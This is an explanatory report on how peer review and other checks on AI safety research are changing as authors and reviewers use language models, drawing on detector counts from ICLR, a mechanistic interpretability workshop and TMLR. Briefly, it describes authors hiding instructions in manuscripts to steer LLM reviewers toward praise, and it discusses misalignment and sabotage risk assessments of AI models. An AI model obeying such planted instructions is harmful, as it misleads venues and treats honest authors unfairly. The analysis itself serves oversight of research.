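# Quality control in AI safety research when authors and reviewers use language models

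## How alignment research is checked, and what language models change

AI alignment research studies how to make artificial intelligence systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Its results include experiments on trained models, mathematical arguments, and estimates of how much harm a given system could do. Other researchers build on these results, and companies rely on them when deciding whether a model is safe enough to release. Quality control means checking whether the results should be believed. Its best-known form is peer review, in which specialists who had no part in a study read it and advise a journal or conference whether to publish it. Much alignment work appears outside journals and conferences, with different checks or hardly any.

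Authors now use large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind products such as Claude and ChatGPT, to write papers. Many reviewers, particularly at computer science conferences, use them to draft or polish reviews, according to surveys that Porsdam Mann, Aboy and colleagues cite in *AI and the Future of Academic Peer Review*. Readers could once treat clear, well-organised prose as weak evidence that somebody had worked hard at the argument. Now an author can get such prose from an LLM with almost no effort, even if little work went into the argument.

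### The routes to belief

Certifying a result gives readers a public reason to believe it. Most alignment experiments belong to machine learning, where the usual certificate is acceptance at one of three large annual conferences: NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems), ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations). Several reviewers, many of whom have submitted competing papers, have a few weeks to judge whether a paper is new, whether its method suits its claim and whether the evidence supports that claim. They normally trust the reported numbers, and few of them rerun an experiment. Reviewers for workshops, the small meetings held alongside the conferences, require less. They look for relevance and promise, and expect unfinished work.

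A journal editor can send a paper back for several rounds of revision, which gives a reviewer time to follow a proof or demand another experiment but delays publication. Porsdam Mann and colleagues cite typical lags of roughly nine to eighteen months between submission and publication across academic fields, which is long enough for an AI company to replace the model a paper describes.

Preprint servers and forums publish work before peers review it. Moderators at arXiv, the server that most AI researchers use, check that a manuscript looks scholarly and is in the right subject category, but they do not judge whether it is correct. On LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum, where much of the field's conceptual work first appears, readers comment and vote after publication. A prominent post may draw a detailed rebuttal from an expert within a day, while an obscure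 one may never be read by an expert. This unevenness helped persuade some alignment researchers to found their own journal. Authors often post a preprint months before a conference decides on the same paper, so a result can gain supporters before any reviewer has reported on it.

AI companies have another way to get their research checked, because much of the evidence about their models is secret. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, writes risk reports arguing that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and it invites outsiders to examine the argument. It tried the format in October 2025, when Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) released *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* with an internal review and an independent one by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. In the August 2026 edition, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment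 (a model's pursuit of goals that its developers did not intend) from "very low" to "low", as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) divides the case for that rating into eight claims, so a critic can accept the rating and still reject one of the claims behind it. The claims include that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that the threat modelling is sufficient.

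In METR's October 2026 *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes gave as their best guess that the risk was indeed low, though mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They also called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". A conference's decision to accept or reject would have hidden the difference between those judgements.

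The terms of the review limit how much readers can rely on it. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight, so they tested the company's reasoning more than its measurements. Anthropic also had the right to veto or redact the review. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions, but readers need to know about the veto to judge the result. An earlier exchange was closer to a journal's rounds of revision. After reviewing part of the February 2026 edition, METR (2026) issued an updated review that anticipated changes to Anthropic's text.

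Outside evaluators can get more access without the public getting more evidence. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give a METR team access like that of its own employees. The team's first large product was *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on how much AI speeds up the company's own research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose the redactions and describe in general terms what was missing, but outsiders have to trust METR about evidence they might otherwise have checked themselves.

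Evaluators also lack an agreed standard. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, objects that companies do not make standardised claims about risk that anyone could clearly verify or falsify, and that there is no agreed way to measure whether a powerful system might try to escape human control. If Cotra is right, an outside evaluation of this kind is closer to an expert opinion than to an audit. Language models also take part in this form of checking. Anthropic's August report includes Claude's review of the company's misalignment assessment.

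### From submission to decision

Peer review at a machine learning conference follows a fixed calendar, and an LLM can do something at every stage of it.

Review begins when authors upload a manuscript, usually without their names. By then, they may have used a model to search the literature, write the code, draft the text and compile the bibliography. Some of this help is benign. Porsdam Mann and colleagues cite an experiment in which readers rated the same scientific content lower when its English looked non-native, and a model can remove that disadvantage by revising the English. But a model can also insert fabricated references, which cite works that do not exist.

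The organisers then screen submissions for length, anonymity and subject. They may desk-reject a paper that fails, which means turning it down without, or regardless of, ordinary review. Software has helped with this screening for decades, mainly by checking for plagiarism. An LLM can also check the references or predict how reviewers will respond, and authors can run the same tests before they submit.

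Conferences next match papers to reviewers, and have long used programs that compare a submission's topics with a reviewer's own publications. Many now also require reciprocal reviewing, in which authors must review other submissions in order to enter their own. A language model can suggest suitable reviewers faster than a chair can, and Porsdam Mann and colleagues mention one study in which a model cut the time needed to identify reviewers by 73%. Authors have less use for models at this stage, beyond help with the abstract and keywords that the matching software reads.

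Each reviewer then writes a summary, lists strengths and weaknesses, and gives a score. Uses of a model at this stage range from harmless help to replacing the reviewer completely. A model can explain an unfamiliar method, test a derivation or tidy the wording of a judgement the reviewer has already formed. It can also read the paper, form the judgement and write the whole review, in which case it is an LLM reviewer. If the reviewer pastes a confidential manuscript into a commercial service, the authors' unpublished work leaves the conference's control. Authors can also hide instructions in the file that a person will not notice but that may steer a model towards praise.

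After the reviews arrive, the authors may send a rebuttal, a written reply that can lead reviewers to change their scores. Authors can use a model to answer every objection at length, in as confident or flattering a tone as they like, and a reviewer can ask another model whether the answer addresses the objection. An area chair, a senior reviewer responsible for a batch of papers, then weighs the reviews and the rebuttal and recommends a decision. A model can summarise the dispute for the chair, but the summary may list one reviewer's fatal objection among minor concerns.

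The damage LLMs do to this process depends on how well it worked without them, and unaided reviewers have a poor record. In a 1998 experiment that Porsdam Mann and colleagues describe, researchers planted eight weaknesses of design or analysis in a manuscript. Reviewers found two on average, and 16% found none. Later experiments gave similar results, and training reviewers helped only slightly, with the gains gone six months later. Reviewers also disagree often. Agreement between journal reviewers averages about 0.17, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The planted errors were in medical manuscripts, and alignment reviewers may do better or worse. Still, acceptance by two or three reviewers was never strong evidence that a paper contained no serious error.

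Early tests of LLMs on the same tasks gave mixed results. GPT-4, now long out of date, found the deliberate mistake in 7 of 13 short computer science papers. In another study, its comments on papers submitted to Nature journals overlapped with a human reviewer's by 30.9%, compared with 28.6% between two humans. Overlap doesn't show that the comments were correct, since two reviewers can agree on a complaint and both be wrong. Checks may also be less independent if the same model drafts the paper, the review and the rebuttal, because a mistake it tends to overlook can pass through all three.

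### Three questions about any paper

People arguing about LLMs in research often conflate three questions that need different evidence: who wrote the text, whether a responsible person checked it, and whether its claims are true.

Suppose two researchers each give a model their notes and ask for a finished paper. One checks every line against the experiment and corrects the errors, while the other submits the output unread. A detector that works from style will treat the papers alike, because a model wrote both. The organisers of the 2026 position paper track at NeurIPS, a section of the conference for papers that argue for a view, conceded that authors who use AI heavily but, in their own belief, responsibly are often indistinguishable from authors who break the rules (NeurIPS, 2026). Even knowing which researcher was careful would not settle whether either paper is correct. The careful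 researcher's experiment code may have a bug that proofreading would not reveal, and the careless researcher's paper may be correct by luck.

A document's version history can show that a person revised a model's draft. A fabricated reference is good evidence that nobody checked that line, though the paper's main result may still be correct. To find out whether a claim is true, somebody has to work through the proof, inspect the data or rerun the experiment. This takes more work than the other checks, and reviewers have the least time for it.

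### How a detector scores a paper

An AI-text detector estimates from a passage's style whether an LLM wrote it. According to NeurIPS, the commercial detector Pangram splits a document into windows of about 250 to 350 words. It assigns each window a probability of containing AI-generated text and flags the window if the probability exceeds 0.75. The document's score is the percentage of windows flagged.

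That percentage is the share of windows that pass the threshold, which can be higher than the share of words that a model wrote. For example, a paper of 6,000 words might be split into 20 windows of 300 words each. If 15 windows pass, the paper scores 75%. But if a model wrote half the words in each of those 15 windows and nothing elsewhere, it wrote 2,250 words, or 37.5% of the paper. A score of 100% means only that every window contains text that Pangram attributes to a model.

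The threshold also discards information, because a window at 0.76 counts the same as one at 0.99 and a window at 0.74 isn't counted at all. Smaller windows would locate machine text more precisely, but they give the program less text to work with, and in tests by NeurIPS it caught less of the model-written text when the windows were smaller.

### Recall, false positives and innocent authors

A venue that wants to enforce a rule has to decide which of these scores justify an accusation, usually by choosing a cut-off. The recall of the resulting check is the share of rule-breaking papers that it catches, and its false positive rate is the share of compliant papers that it wrongly flags. How many of the flagged authors are innocent depends on both rates and on how common rule-breaking is.

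Imagine 1,000 submissions, of which 100 break a rule and 900 comply, and a check with 70% recall. It catches 70 of the offenders and misses 30. With a false positive rate of 1% it also flags 9 of the 900 compliant papers. The organisers then hold a list of 79 papers, and about one in nine of the authors on it has done nothing wrong. Other false positive rates change the list a great deal:

| False positive rate | Offenders caught | Innocent papers flagged | Total flagged | Innocent share of flagged papers |
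|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 70 | 0.9 | 70.9 | 1.3% |
| 1% | 70 | 9 | 79 | 11.4% |
| 5% | 70 | 45 | 115 | 39.1% |

At a false positive rate of 5%, nearly two in five accusations would be false. At 0.1%, the organisers would falsely accuse about one author in the whole pool. NeurIPS reports that internal and external audits found Pangram's false positive rate to be below 0.1%.

When fewer papers break a rule, a paper flagged by the same check is less likely to have broken it. Suppose only 10 of 1,000 papers break the rule, and the check catches 70% of those but also wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It will flag 7 papers that broke the rule and about 10 that didn't, so most of the flagged papers will have followed the rule. A venue can raise the cut-off for flagging a paper to reduce these false positives, but it will usually miss more papers that broke the rule.

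A detector's false positive rate also depends on the venue's rules about model use. A detector's maker can measure how often it flags text that people wrote unaided. But many venues let authors use a model for copy-editing or translation, and a paper edited this way may look more like machine text than one written unaided. Those venues need to know how often the detector flags papers that follow their rules, which a test on purely human writing does not measure.

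## The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, 2024 to 2026

Mechanistic interpretability is the part of alignment research that tries to explain a model's behaviour by the computations inside it. A researcher might look for the internal components that make a model refuse a request, switch them off, and see whether the refusals stop. In *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, their proposal for the 2026 edition of the field's own workshop, Lee and Arcuschin Moreno argue that our ignorance of how neural networks work causes serious problems for safety as well as for science. The workshop has met three times, at ICML 2024, NeurIPS 2025 and ICML 2026. For the 2026 edition, its program chairs estimated how much of the submitted papers and the reviews LLMs had written, which is the most direct measurement of LLM writing inside alignment research.

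Even a careful reviewer has trouble checking papers in this field. The position paper *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) criticises the lack of a standardised system for auditing experiments, and cites two papers that reached conflicting conclusions about the same behaviour. With few agreed tests to apply, reviewers depend heavily on the authors' account of what they did. The workshop's chairs, who are specialists, often read an abstract three times without working out what its authors claimed to have found.

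### From 143 papers to 801

The workshop received 143 submissions in 2024, 320 in 2025 and 801 in 2026. The last two editions were only seven months apart. Two more doublings would bring submissions to about 3,200, close to the number ICLR received in 2022.

Authors give up little by submitting to the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop. It welcomes work at any stage and is non-archival, so they can usually still publish the same work in a journal or at a conference (*Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026*, 2026). The organisers had five weeks to screen, assign, review and judge everything, because submissions closed on 8 May and they had promised decisions by 12 June. The venue had room for roughly 200 posters, so the chairs added a tier of virtual posters for papers that met the quality bar but would not fit in the hall.

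Solo authors wrote about 9% of submissions in 2024 (about 13 papers) and 24% in 2026 (more than 190). That increase makes up a little over a quarter of the workshop's total growth. In 2024, about 6% of submissions came from someone who was first author (usually the person who did most of the work) on more than one paper that year. By 2026 the figure was 19%, and one person was first author on six papers.

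This is what one would expect if coding agents were doing work that used to need a collaborator. An author can now give an agent a research prompt, have it run the experiments, and get back something that resembles a conference paper. But interpretability is also a young subfield that attracts newcomers, and the large AI conferences have grown roughly exponentially. The chairs did not try to separate the effect of AI tools from ordinary growth, but they found that solo papers, and papers by people who were first author on more than one submission, contained more AI-generated text than the average submission.

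### Two screens and a human reader

Before sending anything to reviewers, the chairs ran two automated checks on all 801 papers. One used Pangram to find abstracts that looked heavily AI-generated. The other searched each bibliography for fabricated references. One of the chairs then looked at every flagged paper, and the chairs desk-rejected only those with incomprehensible abstracts or egregious fabrications. They rejected 59 papers, or 7.4%.

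The chairs used the detector to decide which abstracts to read, but gave a different reason for rejecting a paper. A false positive from Pangram therefore did not hurt an honest author whose abstract made sense. The human reading mattered because an abstract usually fits in a single window of text, which is very little for a detector to work with.

The procedure was still uneven, because an incomprehensible abstract could have led to a desk rejection if a model wrote it, but would have passed the Pangram check and gone on to reviewers if a person wrote it unaided. Many poor papers also got through. Reviewers frequently complained to the chairs about spending time on low-effort AI-generated work, so the 59 rejections can't be used to estimate how much of it the workshop received.

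### Which papers did well

For the main analysis, the chairs scored the full text of every paper, using the method and the 0.75 threshold that NeurIPS had applied to its position papers. The share of heavily flagged papers rose over the three editions.

More than 90% of the spotlight papers, which the organisers judged the strongest, scored below 25% on Pangram, a detector of AI-generated text. Scores were higher in each lower tier, and highest among the rejected and desk-rejected papers. Heavily AI-generated papers also had a much lower acceptance rate than papers that read as human-written.

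Desk-rejected papers had high scores partly because the chairs had used Pangram to pick out many of the candidates for desk rejection. The comparison between spotlights and papers rejected after review is better evidence, since human reviewers and area chairs played a large part in those decisions.

Even there, the cause of the low acceptance rate is uncertain. Authors who let a model write the whole paper may also be the ones who did not check their experiments. Experienced researchers may have better ideas and also prefer to write for themselves. Or reviewers may recognise a model's prose, find it tiresome and mark the paper down regardless of its merits. In that case, the low acceptance rate would be weak evidence about whether the papers' claims were true.

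A low score doesn't show that the authors worked without AI. A team that used an agent to write all its code and run all its experiments could still score zero if it wrote up the results by hand.

### The reviews

Nearly all of the reviews in 2024 read as human-written. In 2026, Pangram flagged at least one window of text in half of the reviews, and every window in 17%.

These percentages are coarser than the ones for papers because a workshop review has only a few written fields, each usually one or two windows long. A review of three windows can only score 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. The half with something flagged could therefore include both reviewers who wrote most of the review themselves and had a model tidy one field, and reviewers who never opened the paper. The 17% are more worrying, though some of those reviewers may have reached their own judgement and had a model put it into words.

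The chairs then compared how AI-generated and human-written reviews rated AI-generated papers. To exclude doubtful cases, they counted a paper as AI-generated only if Pangram confidently classified at least three-quarters of its windows as AI-generated, and a review only if Pangram did so for all of its windows. They set matching conditions for human-written texts. The papers counted as AI-generated received an average recommendation of 3.82 from AI-generated reviews and 3.08 from human-written ones.

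That gap of 0.74 points could have arisen even if every reviewer applied the same standard, if the AI-generated reviews happened to fall on better papers. So the chairs made a second comparison using only the 24 heavily AI-generated papers that had received at least one review of each kind. On these papers, the AI-generated reviews' scores were 1.38 points higher on average, and their ratings were also higher on all four components.

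When the chairs compared AI-generated reviews with other reviews of the same manuscript, the gap widened. This counts against the idea that the AI-generated reviews just happened to be of better papers.

Nobody assigned reviewers at random to use a model, so differences between reviewers remain. Those who have an LLM write their reviews may be less experienced or less interested, and may give generous scores with or without one. The score could also affect who writes the text. A reviewer who thinks a paper is bad has a reason to explain the objection personally, while one who sees nothing wrong may let a model fill in the form. Either effect would produce a gap in scores even if using a model did not raise them.

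LLM reviewers might be lenient because they favour prose that resembles their own, or they might be lenient towards all papers. A gap of the same size on human-written papers would suggest general leniency, while a much smaller gap would suggest a preference for LLM-written prose. An experimenter could settle the question by giving models the same study written in several styles, but the organisers of a real workshop can't do this with their submissions.

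The sample of 24 papers is also small. If the differences between the paired reviews had a standard deviation of two points, the 95% confidence interval around 1.38 would run from about 0.5 to 2.2. An effect near the bottom of that range would be a nuisance, and one near the top could change many decisions. The result also does not cover the many reviewers who mix their own text with a model's, because the chairs excluded mixed reviews.

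These findings all depend on one commercial detector, Pangram. The chairs disclosed that Pangram's chief executive, Max Spero, donated the credits used for the scoring. The chairs did the analysis themselves, but Pangram sells AI-text detection and benefits when a venue reports problems with AI text. Repeating the work with a competitor's detector would make the findings more convincing.

Whatever its cause, the gap affects the average scores that area chairs see. If one of a heavily AI-generated paper's three human reviews is replaced by an AI-generated review with a score 1.38 points higher, the paper's average rises by 0.46. Such papers still fared badly as a group at this workshop, despite the higher scores from AI-generated reviews. As the share of AI-generated reviews grows, area chairs will have fewer human scores to weigh against them.

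### Names on rejected papers

The chairs do not want to forbid AI assistance. They value it for finding bugs and for helping people who write in a second language, and they expect that some research with no human in the loop will soon be worth reading. Their example is a counterexample to an old Paul Erdős conjecture, found by an OpenAI model and verified by mathematicians. They ask authors to know what is in their papers and be able to defend it.

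To encourage this, they propose that venues publish every submission, including rejected ones, with its authors' names once anonymous review is over. Most workshops and conferences name authors only if their paper is accepted, though ICLR already names them all. Venues could also publish the reviews and the results of automated checks, such as Pangram scores and warnings about suspicious references. Anyone who kept submitting careless papers would then have a public record of doing so.

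Publishing the names seems to me the stronger half of the proposal.

Unlike an author's name, a detector's score is an estimate, and readers may mistake it for a verdict. At the workshop, a chair looked at every flagged paper before acting. If a venue published raw scores, readers would have to do that check themselves, and a false positive would stay beside the author's name. Publishing names could also discourage beginners, who may not want a rejected first attempt to be permanently public, and a workshop that welcomes unfinished work needs their submissions.

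The chairs wanted to print some high-scoring abstracts so that readers could judge them, but nearly all the authors they asked refused. Instead, the chairs had Claude Opus 4.8 compare the highest- and lowest-scoring abstracts and describe the patterns it found. Readers therefore have a model's description of the problem, with example phrases that the chairs paraphrased.

One reader who commented on the analysis was outraged that authors would not stand behind their own submissions, and doubted that reputation could still restrain anybody, since most people now submitting to machine learning and AI safety venues have none to protect. This is a serious problem for the chairs' proposal, because public records deter people who expect to be in the field for years much more than people who want one line on a CV. Another reader suggested separate venues for heavily AI-assisted safety research, so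 that its authors could share their findings without burdening existing venues.

### TMLR's submission quota

A reply from *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), a journal that takes submissions all year round, described a plan to limit how much each author could submit annually. The limit does not rely on a detector or on reputation. TMLR announced it in June 2026, after single-author papers there had increased 13-fold in a year.

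The simplest limit is a flat cap, such as the twelve papers a year that the database conference VLDB allows. Under a flat cap, a paper counts as much against each member of a ten-person team as against someone who worked alone. Dividing the count equally among the authors has the opposite fault, because anyone can then submit more papers by adding names. Nihar Shah, an editor-in-chief of TMLR, looked for a rule between these two in *How Many Submissions May an Author Make?* (2026).

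Shah starts from a model of how much credit readers give each author. In this model, the lead author of a paper with *a* authors gets a share of 1/H, where H is the harmonic number 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*a*. The lead author of a three-person paper gets 1/(1 + 1/2 + 1/3), or about 55% of the credit. If the paper also uses 55% as much of that author's quota as a solo paper would, adding names gains the author nothing, because the author has room for more papers but gets proportionally less credit for each. If the quota used fell faster than the credit, lead authors would benefit from adding unnecessary names.

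TMLR uses a more flexible version, in which the charge to each author is

1 / (1 + 1/2^p + 1/3^p + … + 1/a^p).

Setting p to 1 gives the harmonic rule, and setting it to 0 splits the charge equally. The organisers set p indirectly, by deciding how many papers a year to allow someone who always works alone and someone who always works in a team of a given size. TMLR's *Submission Guidelines and Editorial Policies* set these numbers at two solo papers and nine papers with nine authors each. Every author starts the year with a budget of 2, so the charge for a nine-author paper has to be 2/9, or 0.22, which makes p about 0.54.

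For example, an author who begins the year with a solo paper uses 1.00 of a 2.00 budget. A paper with two coauthors uses another 0.45, and a five-author paper uses 0.32, which leaves about 0.24. That is too little for a second five-author paper but just enough for one with nine authors. These four papers use 1.99 in total, so the author cannot submit another until January. Two solo papers would have used the whole budget.

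Desk-rejected papers use up budget too, so a careless submission leaves the author with less budget for a better one. Every coauthor must also have enough budget left for the paper. If one member of the five-author team had only 0.30 left, the team could not submit, so a busy supervisor can still block a student's paper. Reviewers and action editors, who handle papers as area chairs do at a conference, get double the budget.

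TMLR's numbers weaken the protection against padded author lists. Shah warns that an author can gain credit by adding names when p is below 1. The table applies Shah's credit model to a lead author whose papers all have the same number of authors.

| Authors per paper | Cost to each author | Papers allowed per year | Lead author's credit per paper | Total credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 2 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
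| 2 | 0.59 | 3 | 0.67 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 4 | 0.55 | 2.18 |
| 5 | 0.32 | 6 | 0.44 | 2.63 |
| 9 | 0.22 | 9 | 0.35 | 3.18 |

An author could submit nine papers instead of two, and collect 59% more credit, by listing eight people who did no work on every paper. TMLR could have prevented this by allowing only five nine-author papers a year, but that would have penalized large teams. In practice, the scheme needs eight people willing to use their own submission budgets on somebody else's papers. Nine people who added one another's names to their papers could submit only nine papers in total, compared with eighteen if each worked alone. TMLR also requires every listed author to have made a substantial intellectual contribution, and threatens people who open duplicate accounts with a lifetime ban.

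A quota like this would have restricted the workshop's most prolific first author according to the number of coauthors, regardless of the papers' quality. Six solo papers would have exceeded the limit by four, while six papers with five authors each would have been within it. The limit protects reviewers' time, but it blocks a careful researcher's third good solo paper while allowing two bad ones from a careless researcher.

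ACL Rolling Review rations reviewing differently. Its *ACL sustainable reviewing policy* (2026), which took effect in October, covers submissions to the main language technology conferences. Each paper must now come with a qualified reviewer or chair, or enter a lottery for the remaining reviewing capacity. Of the roughly 17,000 submissions in May 2026, 38% came from authors with no available publication record. The policy ties the number of papers to the number of people able to review them, but it puts newcomers at a disadvantage, and ACL plans a mentorship system for those who do not yet qualify to review.

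TMLR has since begun to test directly whether authors know their own work. In September 2026, Shah described inviting authors to discuss ten submissions that were headed for desk rejection. Most could not answer basic or technical questions about their papers. These were ten of the weakest submissions, so the result can't be extended to TMLR's authors in general. TMLR nevertheless decided to expand the method. From January 2027, according to its *Towards More Ambitious and Responsible Research* (2026), some authors will have to take an automated interview before their papers can go to full review. An author who has closely studied a paper written by a model should pass the interview, even if the paper is wrong.

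## ICLR 2026: AI-written reviews and the rules that followed

ICLR, one of the three big machine learning conferences, publishes submissions and anonymous reviews while authors and reviewers are still discussing them. In November 2025, this let outsiders measure how much of the reviewing LLMs had done, on about 24 times as many papers as the interpretability workshop received in 2026. The figures cover machine learning as a whole, and ICLR's subject labels don't give a separate figure for alignment because they group it with fairness and privacy.

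### Complaints and a reward

ICLR already required authors and reviewers to disclose any use of an LLM, and held them responsible for whatever it produced. Authors could have a model draft whole sections, or even do an entire piece of research, as long as a human author took responsibility for the result. Reviewers could use a model to improve the grammar and clarity of a review. A reviewer who had a model write the review from scratch was responsible for any falsehood in it, and might also have broken the duty to keep an unpublished paper confidential.

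The chairs also treated an author's hidden instructions to a model as attempted collusion. If the instructions produced a positive review, they would hold both the author and the reviewer accountable.

In November 2025, authors began to share reviews they thought a model had written. *ICLR, LLM-Generated Reviews, and What the Data Shows* collects several. One reviewer complained of white space where the paper had graphics, probably because the model could not process them. Another insisted that information was missing when the paper contained it, and the authors eventually withdrew the paper. A third reviewer pasted in a model's output, including its preamble.

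Graham Neubig, an AI researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, received reviews that were "very verbose with lots of bullet points" and requested unusual statistical analyses. Neubig could not prove that a model had written them, and offered a reward on X for scanning all the submissions and reviews. Max Spero of Pangram replied the next day, according to Glasswings' *Major AI conference flooded with peer reviews written fully by AI* (2025), which reproduces a *Nature* report.

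### Pangram's count

On 18 November, *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, 2025) reported the results of the company's scan of the whole conference. Pangram ran about 75,800 reviews through EditLens, a model that sorts texts into five categories: fully human-written, lightly, moderately or heavily AI-edited, and fully AI-generated. EditLens classified 15,899 reviews (21%) as fully AI-generated and detected some AI involvement in more than half.

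Authors apparently relied on models much less than reviewers did. Daily.dev's *major ai conference flooded with peer reviews written fully by ai* reports that Pangram, using its usual score, rated about 1% of the 19,490 papers as fully AI-generated and 9% as more than half AI-generated. The true figures were probably somewhat higher, because ICLR had already desk-rejected and removed some fully AI-generated papers before Pangram downloaded the rest.

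Pangram also ran EditLens on the reviews from ICLR 2022, which predate ChatGPT, to measure how often it mislabels text written without AI. It mislabelled about 1 in 1,000 reviews as lightly edited, 1 in 5,000 as moderately edited and 1 in 10,000 as heavily edited, and it labelled none as fully AI-generated. Errors this rare could account for only a handful of the 15,899.

The 2022 reviews used as a control included no fully generated or heavily edited reviews, so they cannot show how well EditLens tells the two apart. A reviewer might study a paper, write rough notes in Korean and have a model turn them into an English review. If EditLens labelled that review fully AI-generated, the label would be accurate about who wrote the sentences, but the judgement of the paper would still be the reviewer's.

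Emi argues that many reviewers had let models judge the papers too, because reviews with more AI text gave higher scores on average. If reviewers had only used models to rephrase their own opinions, AI and human reviews should have had the same average score. But, as at the interpretability workshop, reviewers who use a model may be more generous to begin with. Emi also had a commercial reason to emphasise the problem, and ends the article by urging conferences to adopt AI detection. However, Pangram published all its results, so authors and reviewers could look up the labels on their own texts.

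### What the organisers did

Slashdot's *Major AI Conference Flooded With Peer Reviews Written Fully By AI* (2025) reports that reviewers had, on average, two weeks to review five papers, a load that Bharath Hariharan, a senior program chair, called "much higher than what has been done in the past".

On 19 November, ICLR (2025) announced that it would use detectors to decide which papers and reviews to examine, but would act only if an area chair found concrete evidence of a violation. Authors faced desk rejection for extensive undisclosed use of a model, and for false claims or fabricated references. Reviewers who posted very poor reviews containing such errors could have their own submissions rejected. In practice, a reviewer who had a model write the review and never read the paper was unlikely to be penalised if the review contained no obvious mistakes.

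The organisers expected area chairs to find the worst cases within a week or two, and promised to report on the papers and reviewers concerned. A security breach disrupted this plan. Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025) reports that the breach came shortly after the news about the reviews. Somebody exploited a flaw in OpenReview, the website that hosts ICLR's reviewing, and released the names of authors, reviewers and area chairs for a large share of the submissions. Threats and attempts at collusion followed. The organisers froze the discussion, reset all scores to their pre-rebuttal values, and gave every paper a new area chair.

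According to its March 2026 retrospective (ICLR, 2026), ICLR eventually enforced the rules by running two detectors on all the reviews and telling area chairs which ones both had flagged as entirely LLM-generated. Requiring both detectors to agree reduces false accusations but lets through any review that only one catches. Area chairs treated the flag as one sign of a poor review, much as they would treat extreme brevity. Reviewers who repeatedly submit low-quality reviews lose their place in future reviewer pools, as they did before LLMs.

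When checking papers, the organisers mostly looked for fabricated references. A program flagged suspect papers, at least three people checked each one, and ICLR desk-rejected the confirmed cases, though authors could appeal.

In the retrospective, ICLR reported 779 desk rejections for procedural and content violations of every kind, about 4% of the 19,525 submissions that met the format requirements. It did not say how many papers it rejected, or how many reviewers it removed, because of LLMs. When explaining ICLR's new limits, the chairs of the 2027 conference wrote that about 20% of the 2026 submissions had no author on the reviewing committee, and that ICLR desk-rejected a quarter of those. That would be about 980 papers, more than the reported total, so the two sets of chairs must have counted different things. Pangram considered 15,899 reviews fully AI-generated, but without a count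 of punished reviewers, outsiders can't tell how likely a careless reviewer was to be punished.

### Counting by vocabulary

*Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026), a more academic count, appeared two months after Pangram's. It analysed more than 125,000 paper–review pairs from ICLR, NeurIPS and ICML. It found substantial LLM modification in 26.65% of reviews and 3.31% of papers at ICLR 2025, the latest edition it covered.

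Their method uses word frequencies. Suppose a word is ten times as common in text from an LLM as in text by people. A single use means little, but a document with many such words probably contains machine text. The method treats a document as a mixture of the two kinds of writing and estimates α, the share from an LLM. For a document with sentences x₁ to xₙ, it chooses the α that maximises

Σ log((1 − α)P(xᵢ) + αQ(xᵢ)),

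where P(xᵢ) is the probability of a sentence given human word frequencies and Q(xᵢ) its probability given an LLM's. Sharma and colleagues counted a document as LLM-assisted if α exceeded 0.15. A review could pass that threshold if a person wrote five-sixths of it.

| Study | ICLR edition | What it counted | Reviews | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues | 2025 | More than 15% LLM text | 26.65% | 3.31% |
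| Emi | 2026 | Fully AI-generated | 21% | 1% |
| Emi | 2026 | Some AI involvement | Over 50% | Not given |
| Emi | 2026 | More than half AI text | Not given | 9% |

The 26.65% and 21% figures are not directly comparable, so they don't show that AI reviewing declined between 2025 and 2026. Pangram's 21% excludes all reviews that people wrote with some AI help, while the vocabulary method includes those reviews if the help was substantial. Pangram's closest equivalent is the "more than half" of reviews with some AI involvement, though that also includes light editing.

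Pangram found that 9% of papers were more than half AI text. A year earlier, only 3.31% had passed the vocabulary method's looser 15% threshold. Use may have grown quickly, but the vocabulary method may also have missed some AI text. Its word frequencies came from computer science abstracts and LLM paraphrases of them, which may fit full papers poorly, and Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that it may undercount text from models such as Claude and Gemini.

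*The AI Review Lottery* (Latona, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) used GPTZero, another commercial detector, to estimate that reviewers wrote at least 15.8% of ICLR 2024 reviews with AI assistance. The vocabulary method gives 15.5% for the same reviews. The two methods may have flagged different reviews, but their similar totals make the steep rise to 26.65% in 2025 more credible.

### Whether AI reviews favour AI papers

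Sharma and colleagues asked whether reviewers who use LLMs are especially lenient toward papers written with LLMs. They began with the average ratings at ICLR 2024 and 2025, on a scale from 1 to 10. In the table, "human" means α was at most 0.15.

| | Human review | LLM-assisted review | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human paper | 5.12 | 5.37 | 0.25 |
| LLM-assisted paper | 4.15 | 4.78 | 0.63 |

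LLM-assisted papers scored lower than other papers, whether or not the reviewer used an LLM. Reviewers who used an LLM gave both kinds of paper higher scores than other reviewers did, but the difference was 0.38 points larger for LLM-assisted papers. Adjusting for subject area barely changed that 0.38-point gap.

LLM-assisted reviewers could appear to favour LLM-assisted papers even if they could not recognise machine prose. Suppose these reviewers add half a point to every weak paper and nothing to a strong one, whoever wrote it. If 80% of LLM-assisted papers and 40% of human papers are weak, the LLM-assisted papers gain 0.4 points on average and the human papers gain 0.2.

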